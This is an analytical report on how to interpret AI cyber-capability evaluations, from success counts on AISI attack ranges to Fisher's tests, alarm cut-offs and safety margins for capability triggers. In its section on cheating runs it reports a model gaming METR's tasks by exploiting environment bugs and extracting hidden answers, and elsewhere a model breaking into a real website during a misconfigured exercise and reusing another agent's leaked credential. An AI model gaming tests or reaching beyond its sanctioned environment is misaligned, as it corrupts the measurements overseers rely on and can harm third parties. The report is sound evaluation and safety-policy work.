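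AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's report on GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April, according to Digital Today. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Zero Energy results came out on 1 December.

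| Range | Model | Successes | Success rates still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 4% to 51% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, second report | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |
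| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Depends on the number of attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% to 100% |

The last column extends the method for records with no successes to records with some. Each limit is the success rate at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time.

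AISI did not explain why GPT-5.5's result changed from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10. It may have tested a different version the second time, since The Decoder's caption to AISI's May chart calls the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but a caption is weak evidence. Ten new runs of the same model could also easily have produced one more success. If AISI instead regraded the original runs, one run would have changed from failure to success, which would be a reason to check the grading.

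According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot put a number on the difference. AISI deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges, but not into Zero Energy. Both Astra models found their own way by forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes.

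The success rate seems to have climbed in stages on The Last Ones and to have jumped on Zero Energy. The choice of models may explain part of this difference. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, whereas Sol and Astra belong to different generations. An unfinished version of Astra might have solved Zero Energy in three trials out of ten.

### Comparing two success counts

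Opus 4.6 failed The Last Ones ten times, and Mythos Preview then completed it in three of ten trials. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of such a lopsided result if the two models were equally good. In that case, the three successes could have fallen on any three of the 20 trials. There are 1,140 ways to choose three trials out of 20, and in 120 of them all three belong to Mythos Preview:

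C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 120 / 1,140 = 0.105

This is the one-sided version of the test, which counts only results that favour the newer model. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the probability is below 0.05, so 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 falls short. A fourth success would lower the probability to 210/4,845, or 0.043, which would count as significant. The result of a single run should not change anyone's view that much, so evaluators should publish the probability as well as whether it was below 0.05.

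When successes are rare and both models get the same number of trials, the test works much like a series of coin flips. If the models are equally capable, each success is about equally likely to come from either one, so the probability that the newer model gets all of them is roughly 1/16 for four successes and 1/32 for five. The newer model therefore needs four or five successes to show a real change, whether each model gets 10 trials or 30, but it is more likely to reach that number with more trials. The next table assumes that the older model never succeeds and that the newer one has a true success rate of 30%.

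| Trials per model | Successes needed | Chance that the newer model gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 35% |
| 15 | 4 | 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% |
| 30 | 5 | 97% |

With ten trials per model, evaluators would miss this improvement about two-thirds of the time. Five more trials per model would double their chance of detecting it.

Extra trials of older models also help. Before Mythos Preview, six models had made a total of 40 runs on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, and all 40 failed. If Mythos Preview were no better than those models, its three successes in ten runs would have a probability of only 0.6%. But this shows only that Mythos Preview is better than the average of the six. Some of them were probably weaker than Opus 4.6, so their failures are poor evidence about what a stronger model could do.

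Results on several ranges can also support each other. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 trials and the newer version in 6 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 18% of the time. The earlier version never completed Cooling Tower, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 trials. If the earlier version also had ten trials there, chance would produce a gap this large 10.5% of the time. Neither result is convincing alone, but the newer version had 9 of the 12 successes across both ranges, and chance would give it at least that many only 3.4% of the time.

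On Zero Energy, the exact number of Sol's attempts hardly matters for this comparison. Even if Sol had failed only twice, the probability of getting this split between its failures and Astra's 11 successes by chance would be 1 in 78, or 1.3%. A record of how far Sol got would be more useful, because it could show whether Sol was stuck at one step or still making progress when it ran out of time or tokens. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

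### What one success is enough to prove

One valid success proves that a model can do the task, because a model with a success rate of zero never succeeds. No statistical test is needed. This holds even though comparing 1 success in 10 attempts with another model's 0 in 10 is inconclusive. If both models had the same success rate, a lone success would have a 50% chance of coming from either one.

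The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Fisher's test is used to check whether the newer model is better than the older one. If the difference is not significant, the older model may have had the same ability and been unlucky, in which case the onset came earlier than anyone noticed. Treating a non-significant difference as evidence that the newer model lacks the ability would be a serious mistake.

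One success in ten trials is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.5% to 39%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether one success counts as an onset depends on the threshold the evaluators chose. One success in ten is enough to establish a rate above 0.1%, but establishing a rate above 10% takes four, since three fall just short.

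### What warning did the graded scores give?

Irregular tested the same generations of OpenAI models on tasks of varying difficulty, so its results might have revealed an approaching onset while the models still had no successes on the harder ranges. Its Atomic Challenges are short tasks with a single objective. CyScenarioBench contains attacks with many stages. In FrontierCyber, a model must break into real, current software and devices, with no planted flaw and no hint about where to look.

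Irregular published figures for Sol twice, first in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and then in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where Sol was the baseline.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
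| CyScenarioBench | Not given | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Not given | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The trend before Astra gave almost no warning. Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, and the two models scored nearly the same on the short tasks. Anyone extending that trend would have expected Astra to be another small improvement.

Sol's level of performance was more informative than its trend. It completed more than a quarter of its attempts at multistage attacks, so its zero on Zero Energy did not come from a general inability to link steps. Irregular also described specific weaknesses, including hardened targets and work that had to stay coherent over a long period, and Zero Energy involves both. From these results, an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that a modest improvement in those areas might let a model succeed on the range, but could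 not have predicted when that improvement would come.

According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert-level challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%. GPT-5.4 failed all ten of its runs on the range The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 completed two. A model that solves half of the hard individual tasks may therefore be only one release away from completing a chain.

Average scores can still understate how soon models will solve a particular task, because a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. On CyScenarioBench, the odds of success (successes per failure) grew 3.9-fold from Sol to Astra. Astra's 11 successes on Zero Energy imply a success rate of at least 76%. If the odds there had also grown 3.9-fold, Sol's success rate would have been at least 45%. At 45%, five failures in a row occur only 5% of the time, so unless Sol had very few attempts, the odds on Zero Energy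 probably grew by more than 3.9-fold.

FrontierCyber illustrates another problem with graded tests. Irregular sorts its challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty.

| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

For a graded test to give warning of an onset, models should succeed on the easier bands before the harder ones. Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predicted difficulty levels did not match how difficult the challenges were for these models. Evaluators can't assume that models will solve most Hard challenges before they solve any Elite ones.

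The Elite zeros are also a reason not to generalize from perfect results on one range, because "hardened" targets vary widely. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model solved Zero Energy every time. AISI built that range to follow good defensive practice, but it had no security staff responding to the attack, no cloud systems and no real users.

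### Successes that come from a faulty test

Eleven successes in a row rule out luck, but not a fault in the test. A fault may let the model pass every time, and more trials would then only make the false result look more certain.

Zero Energy was misconfigured, which gave the models more access to the company's internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The results are therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over such a network from a foothold, but weak evidence that they could break in from outside. If Sol had the same access, the misconfiguration cannot explain why Sol failed and Astra succeeded.

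Many real attackers also begin with a foothold, and models in The Last Ones start inside the network by design. The misconfiguration changes which threat the result represents more than how serious it is. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

A success may also come from a leaked solution, which the model saw in its training data, found online during the test or picked up from another run. A leak is unlikely to explain successes on Zero Energy, because it was new when AISI tested the models and they had no internet access. Other tests have been less well isolated. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a configuration error at Irregular that connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site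 instead, which did not show that it could solve the exercise.

The same report describes AISI runs in July 2026 that had internet access by design. In one of them, Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Trials are no longer independent if one run can leave behind something that a later run can use.

Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed trials. This hardly affects the score of a model whose true success rate is 50%, but if the true rate is 0.1%, about ten of every eleven recorded successes are false. Even a model that never succeeds has a 10% chance of at least one recorded success in ten trials, and an 87% chance in 200.

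Capture-the-flag tasks reduce this risk because the grader only has to check for the hidden string. This works well as long as the string is not available elsewhere.

### How to count a run that cheated

Sometimes the model itself finds the fault and uses it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

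In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reports three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. That is about 20 months of improvement at the rate METR has measured since 2023. The choice of rule could therefore make an onset appear or disappear without any change in the model.

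Each rule for scoring cheating runs has a bias. If evaluators count cheating as failure, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. If they count it as success, they credit the model with a skill it did not use. If they leave the runs out, the remaining runs may be too easy, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds difficult. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks by excluding cheating runs. A model with two honest successes, four honest failures and four cheating runs scores 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the cheating runs are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

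METR treated none of its three estimates as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Irregular's finding that Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks fits this judgement. But a long-term trend is weak evidence near the onset of a capability, because the onset may break the trend.

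A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. In a cyber evaluation, reviewers should record how the model cheated, since this may reveal another dangerous skill.

### Twenty tests and one false alarm

Evaluators who run many tests will eventually see an improvement that isn't there. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

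1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The Bonferroni correction would lower the limit for each test to 0.25%. After ten failures by the older model, the newer one would then need seven successes in ten instead of four. Mythos Preview's first three successes on The Last Ones would be far too few. The Zero Energy result would pass if Sol had failed at least four times.

In practice, Fisher's test produces fewer false alarms than the 64% suggests, because it is conservative with small samples. If two equally good models each succeed half the time and get ten trials each, about 2% of comparisons give a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 20 comparisons is 35%. If both models succeed only 1% of the time, the risk falls to about two in a million per comparison, because the newer model would need at least four successes by luck.

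Lucky runs are rare on tasks that models almost never complete, so evaluators should worry more about broken tests. Suppose that any success raises the alarm, and that each of 20 tests has an independent 5% chance of containing a fault that lets a model pass without the ability. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 64%, even if no model has the ability and the statistics are perfect.

### Confirming a first success

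A confirmation should check for faults first, because a larger sample from a broken test is worthless. Evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Save the transcript and the state of every machine, and have reviewers trace how the model reached the goal. They should read some failed runs as carefully as the successful one.
2. Repair any fault and run the new model again.
3. Build fresh variants of the task with different passwords, machines and weaknesses, so that a memorised or leaked solution no longer works.
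4. Run the older model on the repaired task and its variants, with the same tools and token budget.
5. Choose the number of trials in advance and compare only the new ones.

Reading the transcript can change how we interpret a success even when nobody cheated. In one of Irregular's tests, Sol had to escape an isolated environment for running code. It noticed that the software's developers had published a bug fix 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fix repaired, and exploited the version that still had the flaw. Sol had turned a public fix into an attack within about five hours, but someone who saw only the score might have thought it had discovered an unknown flaw by itself. Exploiting a published fix is a different ability, though it is also dangerous because many systems remain without the fix for days.

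Testing a model on new versions of a benchmark can show how far its success depends on particular tasks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks on exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have read about some of the older flaws in training, which would have raised its first score. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so the 61-point gap can't be attributed to memorisation alone. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by running an older model on both versions.

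The older model needs to be rerun because its published score may no longer be a fair baseline. Between Irregular's two reports, Sol's results on the short tasks fell by four to six points, and its FrontierCyber score rose from 10% to 15% as Irregular changed the set of challenges. Astra's 38% was a 2.5-fold improvement over Sol on the same set, but would have looked like a fourfold improvement over Sol's first published score. AISI reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges in April and 68.6% in a later comparison with GPT-5.5, though the two figures may cover different sets.

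Evaluators should leave the original successes out of the final comparison because they prompted the rerun. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, and evaluators investigate only if it succeeds in at least three of ten trials. Among the results they investigate, the average observed rate will be 35%. New trials will tend to give a lower rate, which evaluators might mistake for evidence that the first result was false.

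Fifteen new trials of each model would be a reasonable minimum, because ten trials often fail to detect a real improvement. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, the 30 trials for both models would take about two days on ten copies of the range. Failed runs may take longer, but a developer could still finish before most releases.

An older model may already have the ability that a newer one appears to have gained. In Irregular's tests, Sol found severe, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. This could easily have been mistaken for the onset of a new capability. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so Irregular attributed the ability to the previous generation.

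## How should a trigger weigh late alarms against spurious ones?

A confirmed success proves that a capability is present, but a developer that waits for proof may act too late. The amount of evidence a trigger should require depends on how bad a late alarm would be compared with a spurious one.

### The cut-off probability

Let P be the probability, given the test results, that a model has the capability. A developer that does nothing pays the cost of a late alarm, C_late, if the capability is present, so its expected cost is P × C_late. A developer that tightens its safeguards pays the cost of a spurious alarm, C_spurious, if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_spurious. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

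P > C_spurious / (C_spurious + C_late)

The cut-off for P depends only on how harmful a late alarm is relative to a spurious one. If they are equally harmful, the developer should act when P exceeds 50%. If a late alarm is 50 times as harmful, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same rule to decide whether a factory should approve a production process.

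Suppose that evaluators give a new model a 20% chance of having the capability before they test it. A capable model would succeed in 5% of trials, and an incapable one never would. After n failures in a row:

P = (0.2 × 0.95^n) / (0.2 × 0.95^n + 0.8)

Twelve failures lower the probability only to about 12%, six times the cut-off, and evaluators need 50 failures to get below the cut-off. After twelve failures, the developer should tighten its safeguards or keep testing. On a range like Zero Energy, the other 38 trials would cost about $6,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, probably far less than either mistake would cost.

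The table shows how many failures would justify doing nothing under other assumptions, if a capable model still succeeds in 5% of trials.

| Cost of a late alarm, in spurious alarms | Cut-off | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | None | 18 | 45 |
| 50 | 2% | 19 | 50 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 78 | 108 | 135 |

Treating a late alarm as twice as bad adds only about 14 to the number of failures evaluators need. The success rate of a capable model matters much more. With a 20% prior that the model is capable, and a late alarm counted as 50 times as bad as a spurious one, evaluators need 4 failures if a capable model succeeds half the time, but 252 if it succeeds in 1% of trials.

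The number of failures needed also depends on how "absent" is defined. Kaur applies the same rule to a regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. This regulator needs 915 failures to favour a success rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but only 459 if the safe model never succeeds.

Because the cut-off is low, a trigger can fire without a single success. Something similar already happens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show that the models had crossed a threshold.

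### Who sets the costs and the prior

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate the cost of a late alarm. They multiply the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that to keep a model like Claude Mythos Preview from adding more than $1 billion a year in harm, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them.

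This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year, so an alarm three months late would cost about $17 billion. That is about 50 times the cost of a spurious alarm, if the latter is $330 million. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and the result scales with the $500 billion figure. Across its 90% interval, the cost ratio runs from 10 to 100, and the number of failures needed in the example runs from 18 to 63, so twelve trials are too few even at the low end.

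A late alarm is also worse if the developer cannot undo the release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025) lists whether deployment can be reversed among the factors that affect when a model needs testing. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore use a lower cut-off than one that can switch the model off.

Developers have a conflict of interest when they weigh late alarms against spurious ones. A spurious alarm mostly harms the developer, through delays and lost sales, while a late one mostly harms the victims of an attack. If a developer counts only a tenth of the harm from a late alarm, the ratio falls from 50 to 5 and the cut-off rises to 17%. After twelve failures, this developer would release the model without new safeguards, possibly in good faith, because 12% is below its cut-off.

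In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. He wants the public to have a say, because deciding which catastrophes justify expensive safeguards is a value judgement. An outside body could set the cost ratio, and experts without a stake in the release could set the prior. The prior needs as much scrutiny as the costs, because at a ratio of 50, lowering the prior from 20% to 5% shortens the required test from 50 failures to 19. Kaur's reporting template asks developers to state both numbers, and they should do so before the first trial.

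### How far below the threshold the trigger should sit

Safeguards take time to build, so a trigger that fires at the capability threshold fires too late. The safety margin has to cover the time needed to prepare safeguards plus the longest time that a model can go untested:

margin in doublings = (preparation time + time between tests) / doubling time

Suppose safeguards take six months, tests are three months apart and ability doubles every four months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger in one test. The next test detects the change three months later, and the safeguards are ready six months after that. By then, ability has grown for nine months, or 2.25 doublings, a factor of about 4.8. If the capability threshold is a time horizon of 48 hours, the trigger should be at about 10 hours.

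The table gives this factor for other rates of progress and for developers that test more often or prepare their safeguards in advance.

| Doubling time | Six months to prepare, tests every three months | Six months to prepare, monthly tests | One month to prepare, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 months | 22.6 | 11.3 | 2.0 |

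Preparing safeguards early reduces the margin needed far more than frequent testing does. It also protects against faster progress. If the doubling time falls from four months to two after the developer has set a margin of 2.25 doublings, the margin lasts only four and a half months, and the safeguards can arrive four and a half months late.

The cost ratio determines how much weight to give to fast progress. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 10% to a doubling time of eight months, 60% to four months, 25% to three months and 5% to two months. If costs grow in proportion to how late or how early the alarm is, the margin with the lowest expected cost is the smallest one that keeps the chance of a late alarm at or below the cut-off. At a cut-off of 2%, the developer has to cover the two-month case, which requires a factor of 22.6. At 17%, the developer only has to cover the three-month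 case, which requires a factor of 8. The manufacturing paper similarly describes guard bands, the safety margins that factories use, as approximations to a cost-based rule.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that some developers measure their margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) instead of months. The approach it describes, Google DeepMind's, assumes that general ability will not jump far as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually, but assumes no limit on the speed of progress in calendar time. If that assumption holds, a margin in compute still gives the right distance to the threshold when progress accelerates. But people need months to build safeguards, so a developer whose compute is growing faster would have to slow down or widen the margin.

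Jumps are harder to cover with a margin. If one release could gain two doublings on top of the trend, the margin in the example grows to 4.25 doublings, a factor of 19. Nobody knows how large the biggest jump could be, and success on one task can jump while general ability grows smoothly, as happened on Zero Energy. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast what future models will do, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear whether weaker precursor abilities will always precede dangerous ones.

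If a model goes from below the trigger to above the threshold in one step, the developer's only option is to hold it back until the safeguards are ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could help terrorists build a weapon of mass destruction, and says that a developer without adequate safeguards should neither deploy nor even store it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. A margin makes such pauses rarer, but a developer still has to be willing to pause.

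Measurement error can also exceed the margin, as it does for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR's interval spans 3.7 doublings. A developer would be safer comparing the trigger with the top of such an interval than with the central estimate.

### What the trigger should measure

A trigger can be based on end-to-end success, an earlier milestone, an easier version of the task, a general capability score, or the compute used in training, and each of these has its own typical errors.

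| Trigger | Typical cause of a late alarm | Typical cause of a spurious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | Too few trials, and no warning before the onset | A faulty task or a leaked solution |
| Milestone | A shortcut that avoids the milestone | A bottleneck later in the chain |
| Easier version | Success on easy and hard versions arriving together | Defences that only the hard version has |
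| General capability score | A jump on one task that the average hides | General progress without the dangerous skill |
| Training compute | Better elicitation or further training | A large model without the dangerous skill |

Anterola and colleagues propose end-to-end success as a common minimum for cyber risk. Their lowest trigger fires when a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens, a fixed scaffold and a number of trials chosen in advance. This trigger is easy to audit, and nobody has to defend an arbitrary percentage. To avoid depending on one lucky run, they require the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero. But a single success puts that limit above zero, however many trials there were, so one lucky run can still set off the trigger. The trigger is also insensitive with few trials, since a model that completes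 The Last Ones 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of setting it off in ten trials.

An end-to-end trigger fires after the onset by design, but a trigger based on milestones can fire earlier. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected. The first complete attacks came in April. A trigger at 11 steps would have given about five months' notice and one at 16 about two, so neither would have left six months to build safeguards. These levels are also easier to choose in hindsight than they would have been in advance.

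*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends basing triggers on precursory capabilities, meaning skills that the dangerous action requires. If a skill is truly necessary and the test for it is good enough, a trigger based on it can't miss an onset. It may still fire spuriously, since a model can have one necessary skill and lack another. It is also hard to show that a skill is necessary for a network attack, because an intruder may find a way around the step that uses it.

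Biology evaluators have little choice but to use such partial measures, because they can't ethically test whether a model helps an amateur build a real weapon. Anterola and colleagues found no biological equivalent of The Last Ones, and no test at all for the delivery stage, so they declined to propose a numerical trigger.

Easier versions of a task keep the whole chain of steps, so they also test whether a model can combine them. The Last Ones served as an easier task related to Zero Energy, and AISI published the first success on it more than seven months before the first success on Zero Energy. This is one case, involving models from different developers, and the gap could be much shorter next time.

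General capability scores are easy to get for nearly every model, but they gave almost no warning of GPT-6 Astra's jump. Training compute is known even before training ends, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how regulators have used it as a proxy for capability. The EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order required reports above 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that capability can be linked to risk more directly than compute can. Training compute also stays the same when someone gives the model better tools.

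These measures work best for different decisions. A developer can use compute and general scores to choose which models to test, easier tasks and milestones to decide when to start building safeguards, and end-to-end success as grounds for restricting access immediately. Each decision then has its own cut-off. Starting preparations that prove unnecessary does little harm, so much weaker evidence should be enough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for a government-led project, with a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause development.

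### A cheap test followed by a costly one

Evaluators can save time by screening models with a quick test and running a thorough one only on those it flags. Karnofsky calls the thorough test a limit eval, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Teams can then design quicker tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure, with low-cost benchmarks for models behind the frontier and thorough evaluations for the rest.

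Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the capability. The cheap test flags 198 of the capable models (99%) and 320 of the other 800 (40%). Each flagged model then goes through 90 complete trials as confirmation, and any success counts as an alarm. A capable model that succeeds in 5% of trials has a 99% chance of raising the alarm, and an incapable model has a 5% chance because of faults in the confirmation test.

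The last column of the next table adds up the losses, counting a spurious alarm as 1, a missed onset as 50 and the cheap test as 0. The 90 trials count as 0.2 because they would take about six days on ten copies of Zero Energy, a fifth of the month by which a spurious alarm might delay a release.

| Plan | Alarms that are true | Onsets missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model without testing | 20% | 0% | 800 |
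| Act on the cheap test alone | 38% | 1% | 420 |
| Cheap test, then 12 trials | 85% | 54% | 5,480 |
| Cheap test, then 90 trials | 92% | 2% | 320 |
| 90 trials for every model | 83% | 1% | 340 |

Confirming each flag with 12 trials leads to far greater losses than restricting every model without any test, even though a high share of the resulting alarms are true. A flagged model has a 38% chance of being capable, and 12 failures lower that only to 26%. It takes 68 failures to bring the chance below 2%.

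The plan with 90 trials for flagged models is only narrowly the cheapest. If the confirmation cost less than 16% as much as a spurious alarm, developers should run it on every model, and if it cost more than 40% as much, they should act on the cheap test alone. Physicians face the same choice, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities for them, one above which a test is worth running and a higher one above which treatment should start without it. For the 90-trial confirmation, these thresholds are about 0.5% and 52%. A model that the cheap test clears has a 0.4% probability of having the capability, just low enough to skip the confirmation, while a flagged model has a 38% probability, which makes the confirmation worthwhile.

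The first test must be very sensitive, because the confirmation can't catch a dangerous model that the first test has cleared. But sensitivity alone is not enough. Kaur shows that a procedure that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones reveals very little, since a failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of only 1.5. Before an onset, the 99% sensitivity is also only an assumption, because no capable model exists to check it on.

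### Near the frontier or far beyond it

Evaluators have to decide which tests to build long before any alarm. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice by placing all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any of their tests detects. In the model, a test can't detect a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the probability that the estimate is more than x levels below the true level is about e^(−kx), and the average shortfall approaches 1/k.

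In one illustration, the danger threshold is at level 5 and AI systems become one level more dangerous at each time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other.

| Where the tests are sensitive | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | Detect the crossing 0.5 steps late and almost never miss it | 1.5 steps late, missed almost 10% of the time |
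| Only up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps late, missed about 10% of the time | 1.27 steps late, missed 40% of the time |

The delays count only the crossings that the tests detect, so the less sensitive tests seem to get faster in the second row. If the threshold lies beyond the range where the tests work well, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Bova and colleagues also reversed the pattern, with weak tests up to level 6 and strong ones above it. This delayed detection by about one more step, and evaluators badly underestimated the danger before it reached the threshold.

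They conclude that a fixed budget should cover tests close to the current frontier as well as tests of more severe dangers. Evaluators who concentrate on the frontier fall further behind as models improve, especially if danger starts to grow faster. Those who concentrate on a distant threshold can't see models approaching it, and may cut their spending because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late makes both problems worse, because evaluators then have less time to build the tests and know less about the trend.

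The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer. The model leaves out false positives, so it can't be used to estimate how many spurious alarms a larger set of tests would cause. It supports spending on both kinds of test only as a way to avoid late alarms.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) added costs to the analysis. Doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of running it, so evaluators with a tight budget drop the hardest tasks first. In simulations with a threshold of about two weeks of human work, a weighted benchmark score then detected the crossing late or not at all, while a fitted time horizon showed no such delay. But the simulated models followed exactly the kind of curve that the time-horizon method fits, so extrapolating past the missing tasks was bound to work well. Real models may not follow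 that curve.

### The case against wide margins

A wide margin and a low cut-off produce many alarms about models that turn out to be harmless. When the probability is exactly at a 2% cut-off, about 50 of every 51 alarms are spurious. People who see that record may stop responding to alarms. Bova and colleagues list this among the obstacles to good testing, because staff facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and focus on justifying that decision.

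The decision rule can count alarm fatigue as part of the harm of a spurious alarm. Suppose a late alarm does 50 times as much harm as a spurious one, and each spurious alarm makes people one percentage point more likely to ignore the next true one. This increases the harm of a spurious alarm by half and raises the cut-off from 2% to 2.9%. If each spurious alarm makes people ten points more likely to ignore the next true one, the cut-off rises to 11%. Alarm fatigue is therefore a good reason to raise the cut-off only if trust falls quickly.

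The more obvious harm from a spurious alarm is needless delay, which hurts defenders too. Shah and colleagues point out that safeguards can restrict beneficial uses and slow development. They also think it is probably too conservative to put more effort into elicitation than an attacker would. Karnofsky adds that society can adapt after it sees a new ability. If a model makes fraud easier, for example, banks may improve their fraud detection before losses become very large.

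An early alarm from a wide margin does much less harm if it only starts preparations than if it also restricts users. In the example with a margin of 2.25 doublings, the trigger is supposed to fire while the capability is still absent. The developer can spend the following months building safeguards and switch them on only when stronger evidence arrives.

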